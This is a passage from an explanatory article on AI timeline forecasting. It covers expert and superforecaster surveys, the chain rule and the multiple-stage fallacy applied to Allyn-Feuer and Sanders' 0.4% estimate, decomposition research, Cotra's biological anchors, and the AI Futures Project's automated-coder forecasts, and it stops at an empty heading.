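By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the wording, but it defended the question itself. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the authors, also argued that asking a stubborn panelist to predict what others will say separates that person's views from the panel's. He added that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which also rest on other evidence, and titotal accepts this.

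The institute is right that it needs questions it can score, but it can still ask the question readers care about. titotal suggests asking panelists for the probability of each scenario, then asking how likely the panel is to choose each one most often. The first answer would show what panelists believe, and the institute could score the second. The AGI question in wave 8 partly does this, since it asks for the probability of a majority verdict. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that a later study of economists and other groups, by Karger and colleagues, did estimate the probabilities of three scenarios for 2030.

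Correcting the text doesn't turn the wave 1 answers into probabilities, and readers may still be tempted to use them that way. Wave 9, for example, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Calculating an overall probability also requires an answer for moderate progress, and each answer has to be weighted by the probability of its scenario. The 23% is not such a probability, so it would be the wrong weight.

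Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, has also criticized one of the institute's summaries. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' wave 5 answers on when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark, and that the full report gives a very different account from the institute's post.

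### Four months of argument

LEAP members explain their forecasts but don't have to persuade anyone. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where persuasion was part of the task. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants worked in teams and went through four stages of discussion. They were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Each team then wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

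If experts and superforecasters had disagreed mainly because they had different information, four months of this should have brought them close together. Their median forecasts at the end were still far apart:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| Median year for an AI system that passes four set tests | 2060 | 2046 |
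| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |

The Bostrom question depends on one philosopher's judgment, so it has the same weakness as LEAP's AGI question, but more severely. Only 12 to 15 experts answered it, so a few different answers could shift their median. But the date for the four tests, which included a two-hour Turing test and an Atari game, came from 23 or 24 experts and shows a similar disagreement. Across the tournament, the two groups differed most on questions about AI.

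The last row of the table matters most for transformative AI. The groups differed by only ten percentage points on whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists by 2100, but the experts thought explosive economic growth by then was about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did. The typical superforecaster thought AGI would probably arrive this century but almost certainly wouldn't cause explosive growth. Evidence about how AGI would affect the economy might settle this disagreement, but arguments about how soon machines will match people can't.

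The teams' summaries suggest why people did not converge on dates. Those who expected AGI early pointed to the speed of recent progress, to milestones that had arrived sooner than researchers predicted, and to the idea that larger versions of existing systems would be enough. Those who expected it later thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. One team wrote that its members mainly disagreed about whether to project recent trends forward or take a longer view, in which people have made overoptimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years. They could disagree about this even if they knew all the same facts.

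Forecasters also used other people's forecasts as evidence. One team argued for deferring somewhat to Ajeya Cotra and Metaculus forecasters, because they had thought a lot about the question. Deferring is sensible for an individual, but a superforecaster who agrees with an expert may have adopted the expert's view. If so, the two should count as less than two independent opinions.

The wording of the questions affected the answers here too. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 20.5% that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070, a lower probability despite the later date. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree, and some forecasters presumably thought Bostrom would accept less than that. More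 superforecasters answered the follow-up than the tournament question, which could also have changed the median.

By wave 8 of LEAP, the gap between experts and superforecasters had largely closed. LEAP's experts gave about a 40% chance of a majority verdict by 2050, close to the tournament experts' 45.5%, and its superforecasters gave a 40% chance by 2047. The comparison is loose because the participants, definitions and judges all differ. But the rise from 20.5% to over 40% among superforecasters is large, and the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI progress over the next four years seems to have changed superforecasters' estimates more than the tournament's four months of debate did.

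Past accuracy doesn't clearly favour experts or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than experts did.

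## Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages

LEAP's members give a probability for a whole event and then explain it. A forecaster can instead list everything that must happen before transformative AI exists, estimate the probability of each item and multiply. In 2023, one such estimate put the chance of a demanding version of transformative AI arriving by 2043 at 0.4%. In AI Impacts' survey of researchers that year, the median probabilities for 2043 were 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation of labor. Critics question whether every stage is necessary, and whether people can estimate the stages without making the final probability too low.

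### The chain rule

If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are the stages, the probability that all of them happen is

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all earlier stages)

The vertical bar means "given". This formula, the chain rule, holds exactly for any events, whether or not they influence one another.

Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 equally likely futures, researchers invent the necessary algorithms by the deadline. In 300 of those 600, running the algorithms becomes cheap enough, and 240 of those 300 avoid a war that would stop everything. Transformative AI then arrives in 240 of the 1,000 futures, or 24%, which is 60% × 50% × 80%. The 80% is the share of the 300 futures that avoid war, which could be quite different from the share of all 1,000 that do.

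Applying the rule takes four steps:

1. Write down each stage precisely enough that someone could check it, and remove any stage the event could do without.
2. Take the stages in order. Before giving a number, imagine a world where all the earlier stages have succeeded by the deadline, and ask what else is probably true of that world.
3. Look for other routes. If the event could happen even though a stage fails, widen that stage to cover the alternative, or estimate the alternative separately and add it.
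4. Compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole event, preferably one written down beforehand.

A forecaster can learn from a mismatch between their direct estimate and the product of their stage probabilities. If the direct estimate is 20% but the ten stages multiply to 0.4%, the stages would have to average about 85% to match it. Either the forecaster thinks several stages are much more likely than the assigned probabilities imply, or the direct estimate was too high.

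### Ten stages to transformative AGI

The best-known estimate of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and stress how demanding it is. Superhuman AI that costs more than human workers would not meet the definition, nor would cheap AI that does some jobs very well but can't do others.

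They divide the path into ten stages. Each probability assumes that all the stages above it have succeeded.

| Stage, by 2043 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Easier problems, such as self-driving, have taken longer than expected |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Many skills need slow practice in the real world |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | Efficiency has to improve by about five orders of magnitude |
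| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | Nearly all valuable tasks include physical ones |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Factories and power plants take years to build |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments may restrict AI |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | Earlier systems could cause a setback |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | China could invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made |
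| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | A severe one would disrupt research and supply |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | Investment could collapse |

The first five stages multiply to 1.06% and the last five to 37.7%. Together they give 0.4%.

The definition accounts for some of this. If it covered only cognitive work, the robot stage would not be needed, and the answer would rise to 0.67%. The probability for chips and power should rise too, since fewer machines would be needed. Transformative AI in the broader sense doesn't require machines to do nearly all valuable tasks, so 0.4% is too low for it, even for someone who accepts every number in the table.

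Even if the technology were certain to succeed, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures for the last five stages imply a 62% chance that regulation, AI, war, disease or economic collapse would delay it past 2043. That risk depends partly on when the technology is ready. If the danger is the same every year and the technology takes ten years rather than twenty, the chance of avoiding all five causes of delay rises from 38% to 61%.

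### What has changed since 2023

The technical arguments for the first five probabilities were written a few months after ChatGPT's release, and several now look dated. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of words). That price is for a fixed and fairly modest ability, and harder work takes far more computation. It therefore isn't quite the quantity in the third stage, but the size of the fall makes the 16% estimate look low.

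Self-driving cars are no longer such a good example of slow progress either. By April 2025, Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. Robots have also become cheaper. The Chinese firm Unitree launched a humanoid for $16,000 in 2024, though such robots are still far from being capable workers. AI systems now do a good deal of programming, which could speed up the search for better algorithms.

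Suppose a reader raises the probabilities of the first three stages from 60%, 40% and 16% to 90%, 60% and 50%. The total becomes 2.8%, seven times the original but still small. Even if all three stages had already succeeded, the other seven would limit the total to 10%. Somebody who thinks the probability is 30% must therefore also disagree with the estimates for robots, factories or derailment, and progress in language models is weaker evidence about those. But the reader should reconsider the later estimates too, since cheaper and more capable AI would probably help to design robots and chips.

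### How sensitive the product is

The ten probabilities have an ordinary average of 64%, but the relevant average is their geometric mean of 58%, which is the single probability that gives the same product when used ten times. Small changes to it have large effects:

| Probability of each of ten stages | Product |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising each of the ten stage probabilities from 58% to 80% multiplies the final probability by about 25. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of avoiding a derailing regulation over twenty years is 70% or 85%. If all ten estimates are too low by a similar amount, an outcome that looks "almost impossible" can be "quite possible". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders draw the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic, arguing that a result above 10% requires stage probabilities that feel unreasonably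 high.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers run sensitivity analyses on influential forecasting models. Any reader can do this for a product of stages by changing one probability at a time. The third stage is the obvious place to start because it has the lowest probability in the table, so changing it can raise the total the most. Raising it from 16% to 80% multiplies the total by five.

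### Hidden dependence between stages

Changing one probability at a time doesn't reveal an error that affects all of them. Suppose there are five stages, and the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to AI. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening in a favourable world and a 10% chance in an unfavourable one. Within either world, the stages are independent.

A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is and considers any stage by itself will correctly put it at 50%. Multiplying five of these gives 0.5⁵, or 3%. But the true probability is

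½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 30%

The naive answer is too low by a factor of nearly ten, although every one of its inputs is correct as an unconditional probability. The chain rule gives the right answer because each success is also evidence that the world is favourable:

| Stage | Probability given earlier successes | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 89% | 37% |
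| 4 | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 90% | 30% |

After one success, the chance that the world is favourable is 90%. That is enough to raise the forecaster's probability of success at the second stage from 50% to 82%, even with no new information about that stage itself.

For AI, the shared factor could be how hard intelligence is to build, how much money investors will spend, or when the first stage succeeds. The third is easy to overlook. Suppose the algorithms arrive by 2043 and are equally likely to arrive early or late. If they arrive early, there is a 70% chance that AI learns quickly enough and a 60% chance that factories expand enough. If they arrive late, each chance is 10%.

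Fast learning then has a 40% probability given the algorithms. In seven out of eight futures where AI learns quickly enough, the algorithms came early, so factories have a 54% chance given fast learning, and the joint probability is 21.5%. A forecaster who conditions only on "the algorithms exist by 2043", without asking when they probably arrived, would give factories a 35% chance and get a joint probability of 14%, which is about a third too low.

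Dependence between stages can also lower the product of their probabilities. If the quickest way to build chip factories also makes a war over Taiwan more likely, success in building them should reduce the estimated probability of avoiding war. Forecasters have to judge the direction of the effect case by case, but when stages share a common cause, such as money or general technical difficulty, success at one usually suggests that success at the others is more likely.

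### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave each one a 50% chance (0.5⁶ is 1.6%). Trump won the nomination the following year. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this forecast as his main example of a mistake he thinks people make whenever they argue that something is unlikely by listing many things that must happen first.

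The most important of three complaints by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is that people multiply absolute probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones (quoted in jefftk, 2016, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*). Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring. He should have assumed that Trump had already won the early states, and asked what those wins would imply about the candidate and the voters.

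Yudkowsky also argues that people overlook other ways of reaching the goal, so they count stages that aren't needed, and that they prefer middling probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses Trump as an example. By late March 2016, prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at about 75%, roughly equivalent to an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance at the convention once he had them. A forecaster who had read about overconfidence might hesitate to say 90%, but anyone who refuses to give such high probabilities can make any event look nearly impossible by dividing it into enough stages.

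The Trump example is weak evidence that staged estimates are usually too low, because Yudkowsky chose it after the result, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Showing such a pattern would require collecting many staged estimates in advance and counting how often the events occurred. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" also wrongly suggests that dividing an event into stages is itself an error. The chain rule is a theorem, and Yudkowsky's complaints are about putting the wrong probabilities into it.

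### Did Allyn-Feuer and Sanders commit it?

The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* includes a long debate about these complaints. One commenter called the case for the estimate "unnecessarily conjunctive" because it requires success at every stage, even though great success in one area could make up for a shortfall in another. The commenter compared this to saying that the sum of five random quantities with bell-shaped distributions has a 1/2⁵ chance of exceeding its mean, because each quantity must exceed its own mean, when the correct chance is one half.

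Multiplying the probabilities of stages can give too low an estimate when success at one stage could make another unnecessary. Suppose the cost of running AI must fall by a factor of 100, and better chips and better algorithms are each equally likely to cut it by a factor of 1, 10 or 100, independently. If a forecaster treats a cut of at least 10 from chips as one stage and a cut of at least 10 from algorithms as another, the product is ⅔ × ⅔, or 44%. But a cut of 100 from algorithms is enough without any help from chips, and vice versa. Six of the nine equally likely combinations reach at least 100, so the actual probability is 67%.

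The commenter later conceded that part of the criticism was unfair. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, and they combine hardware and software gains in the single cost stage, so that stage avoids the error in the example. The commenter was still unsure what the 60% and 40% probabilities before it were supposed to measure.

One of the two authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities throughout. He wrote that their unconditional estimates for some stages would be far lower, because progress towards AGI would speed up the later work. His reply answers the charge that they forgot to condition, but it doesn't show that they conditioned enough, which is harder to do and hard for a reader to check. In the example with two kinds of world, later probabilities rise to 90%, whereas in the paper the five technical probabilities are, in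 order, 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%. This pattern doesn't prove a mistake, since some stages are harder than others, but it gives no sign that assuming early success made the authors much more optimistic about later stages.

Another reply in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* argues that if training an early AGI takes enormous computing power, that AGI can't help build the chip factories and power plants needed to train it. Any help would have to come from weaker predecessors, such as improved narrow AI or human-level AI that is too expensive for wide use. According to the reply, experience with such systems makes a sudden explosion in factory construction unlikely. The logic is sound, but how much it matters depends on how useful the predecessors are. The commenter expected AI to transform research long before it could learn as efficiently as a person, and therefore thought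 that AI systems would automate physical work after they had already automated much of research and development.

The commenter and the author disagreed most clearly about how fast AI could learn. The commenter pointed out that people become capable researchers after about 20 years of experience, so AI running at ten times human speed could do the same in two, and pooling experience from many copies should make it faster still. The author agreed with nearly all of this but thought the need to learn in the real world would slow AI down. He found it hard to imagine, for example, AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children. A computer can play millions of games of Go overnight because it can simulate the board perfectly and determine who won, but companies developing self-driving cars have to pay for fleets and human supervisors because traffic simulations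 are imperfect and collisions are expensive.

He then described a way around the problem. AI could first learn to do AI research, use that to become good at learning in general, and then learn to teach swimming without any child drowning. The procedure's third step is meant to catch alternatives like this. If this one is plausible, 40% for fast learning is too low, and he said he was open to a higher figure. His co-author was more pessimistic about this stage.

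He also argued that the total was small because they were unsure about each stage, and that the commenter was more confident than they were. This is only partly right. Independent doubts do accumulate, but doubts that share a source don't accumulate in the same way. A forecaster who is unsure whether AI progress is generally easy should become less unsure after the first few successes, so this kind of uncertainty is a reason to assign higher conditional probabilities to later stages.

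Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a better defence in their own paper, where they apply the framework to 2100 instead of 2043 and get 41%. Ten stages can only multiply to 41% if their probabilities average about 91%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were willing to use high probabilities when they thought there was enough time. Their 0.4% reflects their beliefs about the next twenty years, so anyone who disputes the estimate has to dispute those beliefs.

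### The opposite error

Listing alternative routes to an event can exaggerate its probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains that slightly high estimates for each route combine into a total that is much too high, just as slightly low estimates for successive stages multiply into a total that is much too low. If an event has ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, it has an 18% chance overall. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, because that sounds suitably modest, will get 40%.

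People don't have to do any arithmetic to make this mistake. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more likely. In their model, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s, the support, measures how strong the evidence for a description seems. Naming an event's components tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would not have thought of and makes others more vivid.

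In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Those asked about natural causes gave an average of 58%. The average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73% for the same set of deaths.

In AI forecasting, this effect can raise or lower the estimated probability of AGI. Suppose a reader's support is 1 for "AGI by 2043" and 4 for "no AGI by 2043", so they give AGI a 20% chance. If an article describes several routes to AGI and raises its support to 3, the probability rises to 3/7, or 43%. If the article instead describes several obstacles and raises the support for "no AGI by 2043" to 9, the probability of AGI falls to 10%. The estimate can change in these ways even if the article tells the reader nothing they didn't already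 know.

Support theory holds that people judge an outcome more likely when the ways it could happen are listed separately. A forecast with ten necessary stages lists ten ways to fail, which is another reason to suspect that staged estimates are too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name five kinds of derailment whose probabilities combine to 62%. Someone asked how likely outside events are to delay AGI past 2043, assuming the technology would otherwise be ready, might well give a lower probability. An experiment could ask half of a group the single question and the other half the five separate ones. A difference between their overall estimates would show that the list affects the forecast, but not which version is right, since people asked the single question may overlook risks such as pandemics.

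People tend to overlook possibilities that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw a full list of causes and assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the list with three branches removed, including the starting and ignition systems. This group should have assigned 47% to "all other problems", but assigned only 14%. Forecasters who lay out a single path to AGI will probably give too little weight to other paths, and adding a stage called "or some other way" is unlikely to fix this by itself.

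### Does splitting a judgement make it more accurate?

Experiments suggest that splitting a problem into parts can improve estimates of quantities. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Some people answered directly, while others estimated parts of the problem, which the researchers combined into a total. The combined estimates were more accurate, especially for questions about which people knew little.

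*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested when splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. It first reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Splitting helped with the nine that involved very large and uncertain quantities but not with the other six. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, with the same result. For quantities that were neither extreme nor very uncertain, splitting often made the estimates worse. A person who already has a decent sense of the total can lose accuracy by building it from several guesses.

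Splitting a forecast of transformative AI might help because the subject is so uncertain, and the experiments are a reason to try it. They are only a weak reason to trust the result. The participants estimated quantities that could be too high or too low by a large factor, so errors in different parts could cancel. A probability cannot exceed 100%, and if forecasters avoid numbers near that limit, their errors all lower the product instead of cancelling. The participants also multiplied quantities like the number of families and the share with a camera, and didn't have to imagine how one answer would change if another turned out well.

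Direct judgements of compound events are biased in the opposite direction. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most chose the seven draws, which had only a 48% chance of winning. People seem to start from the 90% and not reduce it enough.

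Professional forecasters make a related error. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report that people at a forecasting conference in 1982 put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14% on average. A second group gave 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, but the invasion supplies a reason for the suspension and so makes it seem more plausible. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. A detailed account of how AI companies reach AGI may seem more likely than it is for the same reason.

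A forecaster who judges the whole event at once may overestimate its probability because the story is persuasive, while one who multiplies the probabilities of its stages may be too cautious at each stage. When the two estimates differ, finding the stages responsible is more useful than averaging them. If the direct judgement seems high because the forecaster never thought about power supply, the product deserves more weight. The direct judgement deserves more weight if the product seems low because the forecaster chose ten numbers near 60% that felt safe.

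### Where disagreement and ambiguity go

People can locate a disagreement more precisely in a staged estimate than in a survey answer. The forum commenter could object specifically to the cost stage and explain that its 16% seemed to depend on an implausible view of how much computation a brain does, a view the author denied holding. Two people who exchanged only their totals of 0.4% and 30% would have had much less to discuss.

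But the disagreement remains, and modest differences at each stage can produce a large difference in the total. Someone who gives each of ten stages a 60% probability gets a total of 0.6%, while someone who gives each 78% gets 8%, about 14 times as much. The two might feel that they nearly agree on any single stage. If each is instead more optimistic than the other on some stages and less on others, the differences partly cancel, and their totals may match even though they disagree about almost every stage.

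Some disagreements don't appear in the stage probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published one probability per stage, although they differed on fast learning. A reader who thinks a stage is unnecessary has to set its probability to 100% or change the sequence of stages.

The wording of each stage can be ambiguous. The commenter asked whether the 60% for algorithms meant algorithms that would work with unlimited computing power, and was surprised that anyone would doubt those so much. The author answered that he meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. Either meaning works if the later stages are consistent with it. If algorithms in the author's sense have a 50% chance, and low running costs have a 40% chance given those algorithms, the total is 20%. With the looser meaning, algorithms might be certain and low costs have a 20%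 chance, which gives the same total. But a forecaster who combines the 50% from the first meaning with the 20% from the second gets 10%, which counts the difficulty of finding efficient algorithms twice.

A group can make the same kind of error by averaging its members' answers stage by stage. Suppose one expert gives each of five stages a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. The average for every stage is 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. Multiplying each expert's answers separately gives 59% and almost zero, which average to 30%. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with favourable and unfavourable worlds. Anyone collecting stage probabilities from several people should therefore multiply each person's numbers together before combining the results.

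## Weighting rival models and simulating AI progress

Multiplying stages suits a forecaster who has one path in mind and doubts that AI developers will reach the end of it. A forecaster who is unsure which account of the path is right can give each account a weight and add up the results. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and implies a probability Pᵢ(Y) of transformative AI by year Y, then

P(by year Y) = w₁ × P₁(Y) + w₂ × P₂(Y) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(Y)

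One approach is to assign weights to rival hypotheses. The weights must add up to 100%, and only one of the hypotheses can be true. Another approach is Monte Carlo simulation, which means writing equations for AI progress, drawing the uncertain inputs from probability distributions many times, and counting how often a milestone arrives by a given year. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known example of weighting, and the AI Futures Project's models are the best-known simulations.

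### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and when somebody would be able to afford it. By "transformative" she meant software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Nobody knew the amount of computation needed, so she compared it with quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

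Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so growing up takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. She estimated about 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. She gave most of her weight to hypotheses between these extremes.

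| Hypothesis | What training a transformative system takes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What a brain does while a person grows up, plus an allowance for less efficient machines | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network of roughly brain size that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
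| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as evolution used | 10% |
| None of these | Considerably more than the anchors suggest | 10% |

The delay before feedback matters because the network has to keep running until it finds out how well it did. If each attempt lasts a day instead of a second, it takes 86,400 times as much computation. (Cotra's "horizon" is this delay, which is different from METR's time horizon.)

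The last row is included because the list may be incomplete. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of the weight over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they all greatly underestimate the requirement. Her cumulative curve therefore could not rise above 90%.

### From computation to a date

To turn each requirement into a date, Cotra forecast how much training computation the richest project could afford:

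affordable computation = spending × computation per dollar × gain from better algorithms

She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of a large country's GDP. While all three trends last, they multiply affordable computation by about 2.5 a year. At that rate, going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP would take more than 40 years, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of anchor.

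The next table shows how the sum works. The weights are Cotra's, but the probabilities are invented.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Invented probability by 2050 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 85% | 17% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Genome | 10% | 45% | 4.5% |
| Evolution | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
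| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

A reader who rejects the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, and moves their 25 points of weight to the short horizon, gets 66%. Another reader might accept all the weights but dispute the 60% for the medium horizon. The method's main attraction is that each disagreement can be traced to a specific part of the calculation.

Cotra's own inputs gave about a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Two years later, in *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines*, she moved her median to about 2040, which AI Prophecy Index's *Thinker Profile* also records. Her new probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that she now thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, which in effect gave it more weight. Another was that she had a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI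 in mind, so part of the shift reflects a change in the event being forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with correctly predicting that larger models would keep improving and with foreseeing the AI boom, but says a date around the 2050s for transformative AI no longer seems plausible.

### What the weights did not cover

All of Cotra's hypotheses used the same forecast of affordable computation, so an error in it would have shifted every date, whatever weights she gave them. Errors in such inputs can move a forecast by years, as happened with Tom Davidson's later model. It took its training requirement from the biological anchors and originally gave AGI in 2040 with his settings. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms improved faster than he had expected, and updating the model to reflect this gives median dates in the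 late 2020s or early 2030s.

Different people can also get very different dates from the same spreadsheet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of AI 2027, has recalled adjusting each of Cotra's inputs to match his own views and getting a median of about 2030. The model is still useful, since he and Cotra could compare their inputs one by one, but Cotra's date of 2052 depended at least as much on her judgement as on the biology.

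Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* examines. He argued that machines would use computation so differently from brains that the brain's consumption was almost useless for predicting when AI would arrive. Reweighting the anchors can't resolve this objection, because they all assume the comparison is informative. The 10% for "none of these" covers only the possibility that the anchors are too low, so it doesn't account for a new method that would make transformative AI possible with far less computation.

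Forecasts based on brain comparisons have a mixed record. The roboticist Hans Moravec used such a comparison in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks such forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with what most people would have said at the time.

### A simulation small enough to do by hand

The most important milestone in the AI Futures Project's recent work is the automated coder, which the project defines as an AI that "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work", replacing the whole coding staff. One way to estimate when it will arrive is to extend the trend in time horizons until they reach a length that seems sufficient.

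The following illustration is not the output of the project's model. Suppose that the time horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and that an automated coder needs one of 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 645, or 9.3 doublings:

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

At four months per doubling, this takes 37 months and ends in mid-2029. At seven months, it takes 65 months and ends in late 2031. If an automated coder needs a horizon three times as long, the trend needs another 1.6 doublings, which adds about six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one.

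| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 6,000 hours | Around the end of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

If the four results are treated as equally likely runs, the chance of an automated coder is 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2031. A real simulation has many more inputs and runs but calculates its percentages the same way. The dates here depend more on the doubling time than on the required horizon, because a slower trend lengthens every doubling, while a higher requirement only adds one or two doublings.

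### The model behind AI 2027

The timelines model that accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025 forecast a similar but somewhat more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines this as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters estimated its arrival date in two ways. In the time-horizon method, they extended METR's trend, much as above. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, they estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, then added time for everything that separates a high score from replacing real engineers.

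The original forecasts, as AI Futures Project tabulates them, had these medians and 80% intervals:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks-and-gaps method |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Three forecasters from FutureSearch | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |

The FutureSearch forecasters' estimates were four or five years later. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, they roughly agreed with the AI Futures Project about when AI would master RE-Bench but expected a much longer wait after that before AI could do an engineer's whole job. Further progress on RE-Bench would therefore not have settled the disagreement.

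Revised versions dated May 2025 moved Lifland's medians to 2029 and 2030. They also widened his intervals, which extended to 2052 for the time-horizon method and 2095 for the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

### titotal's critique

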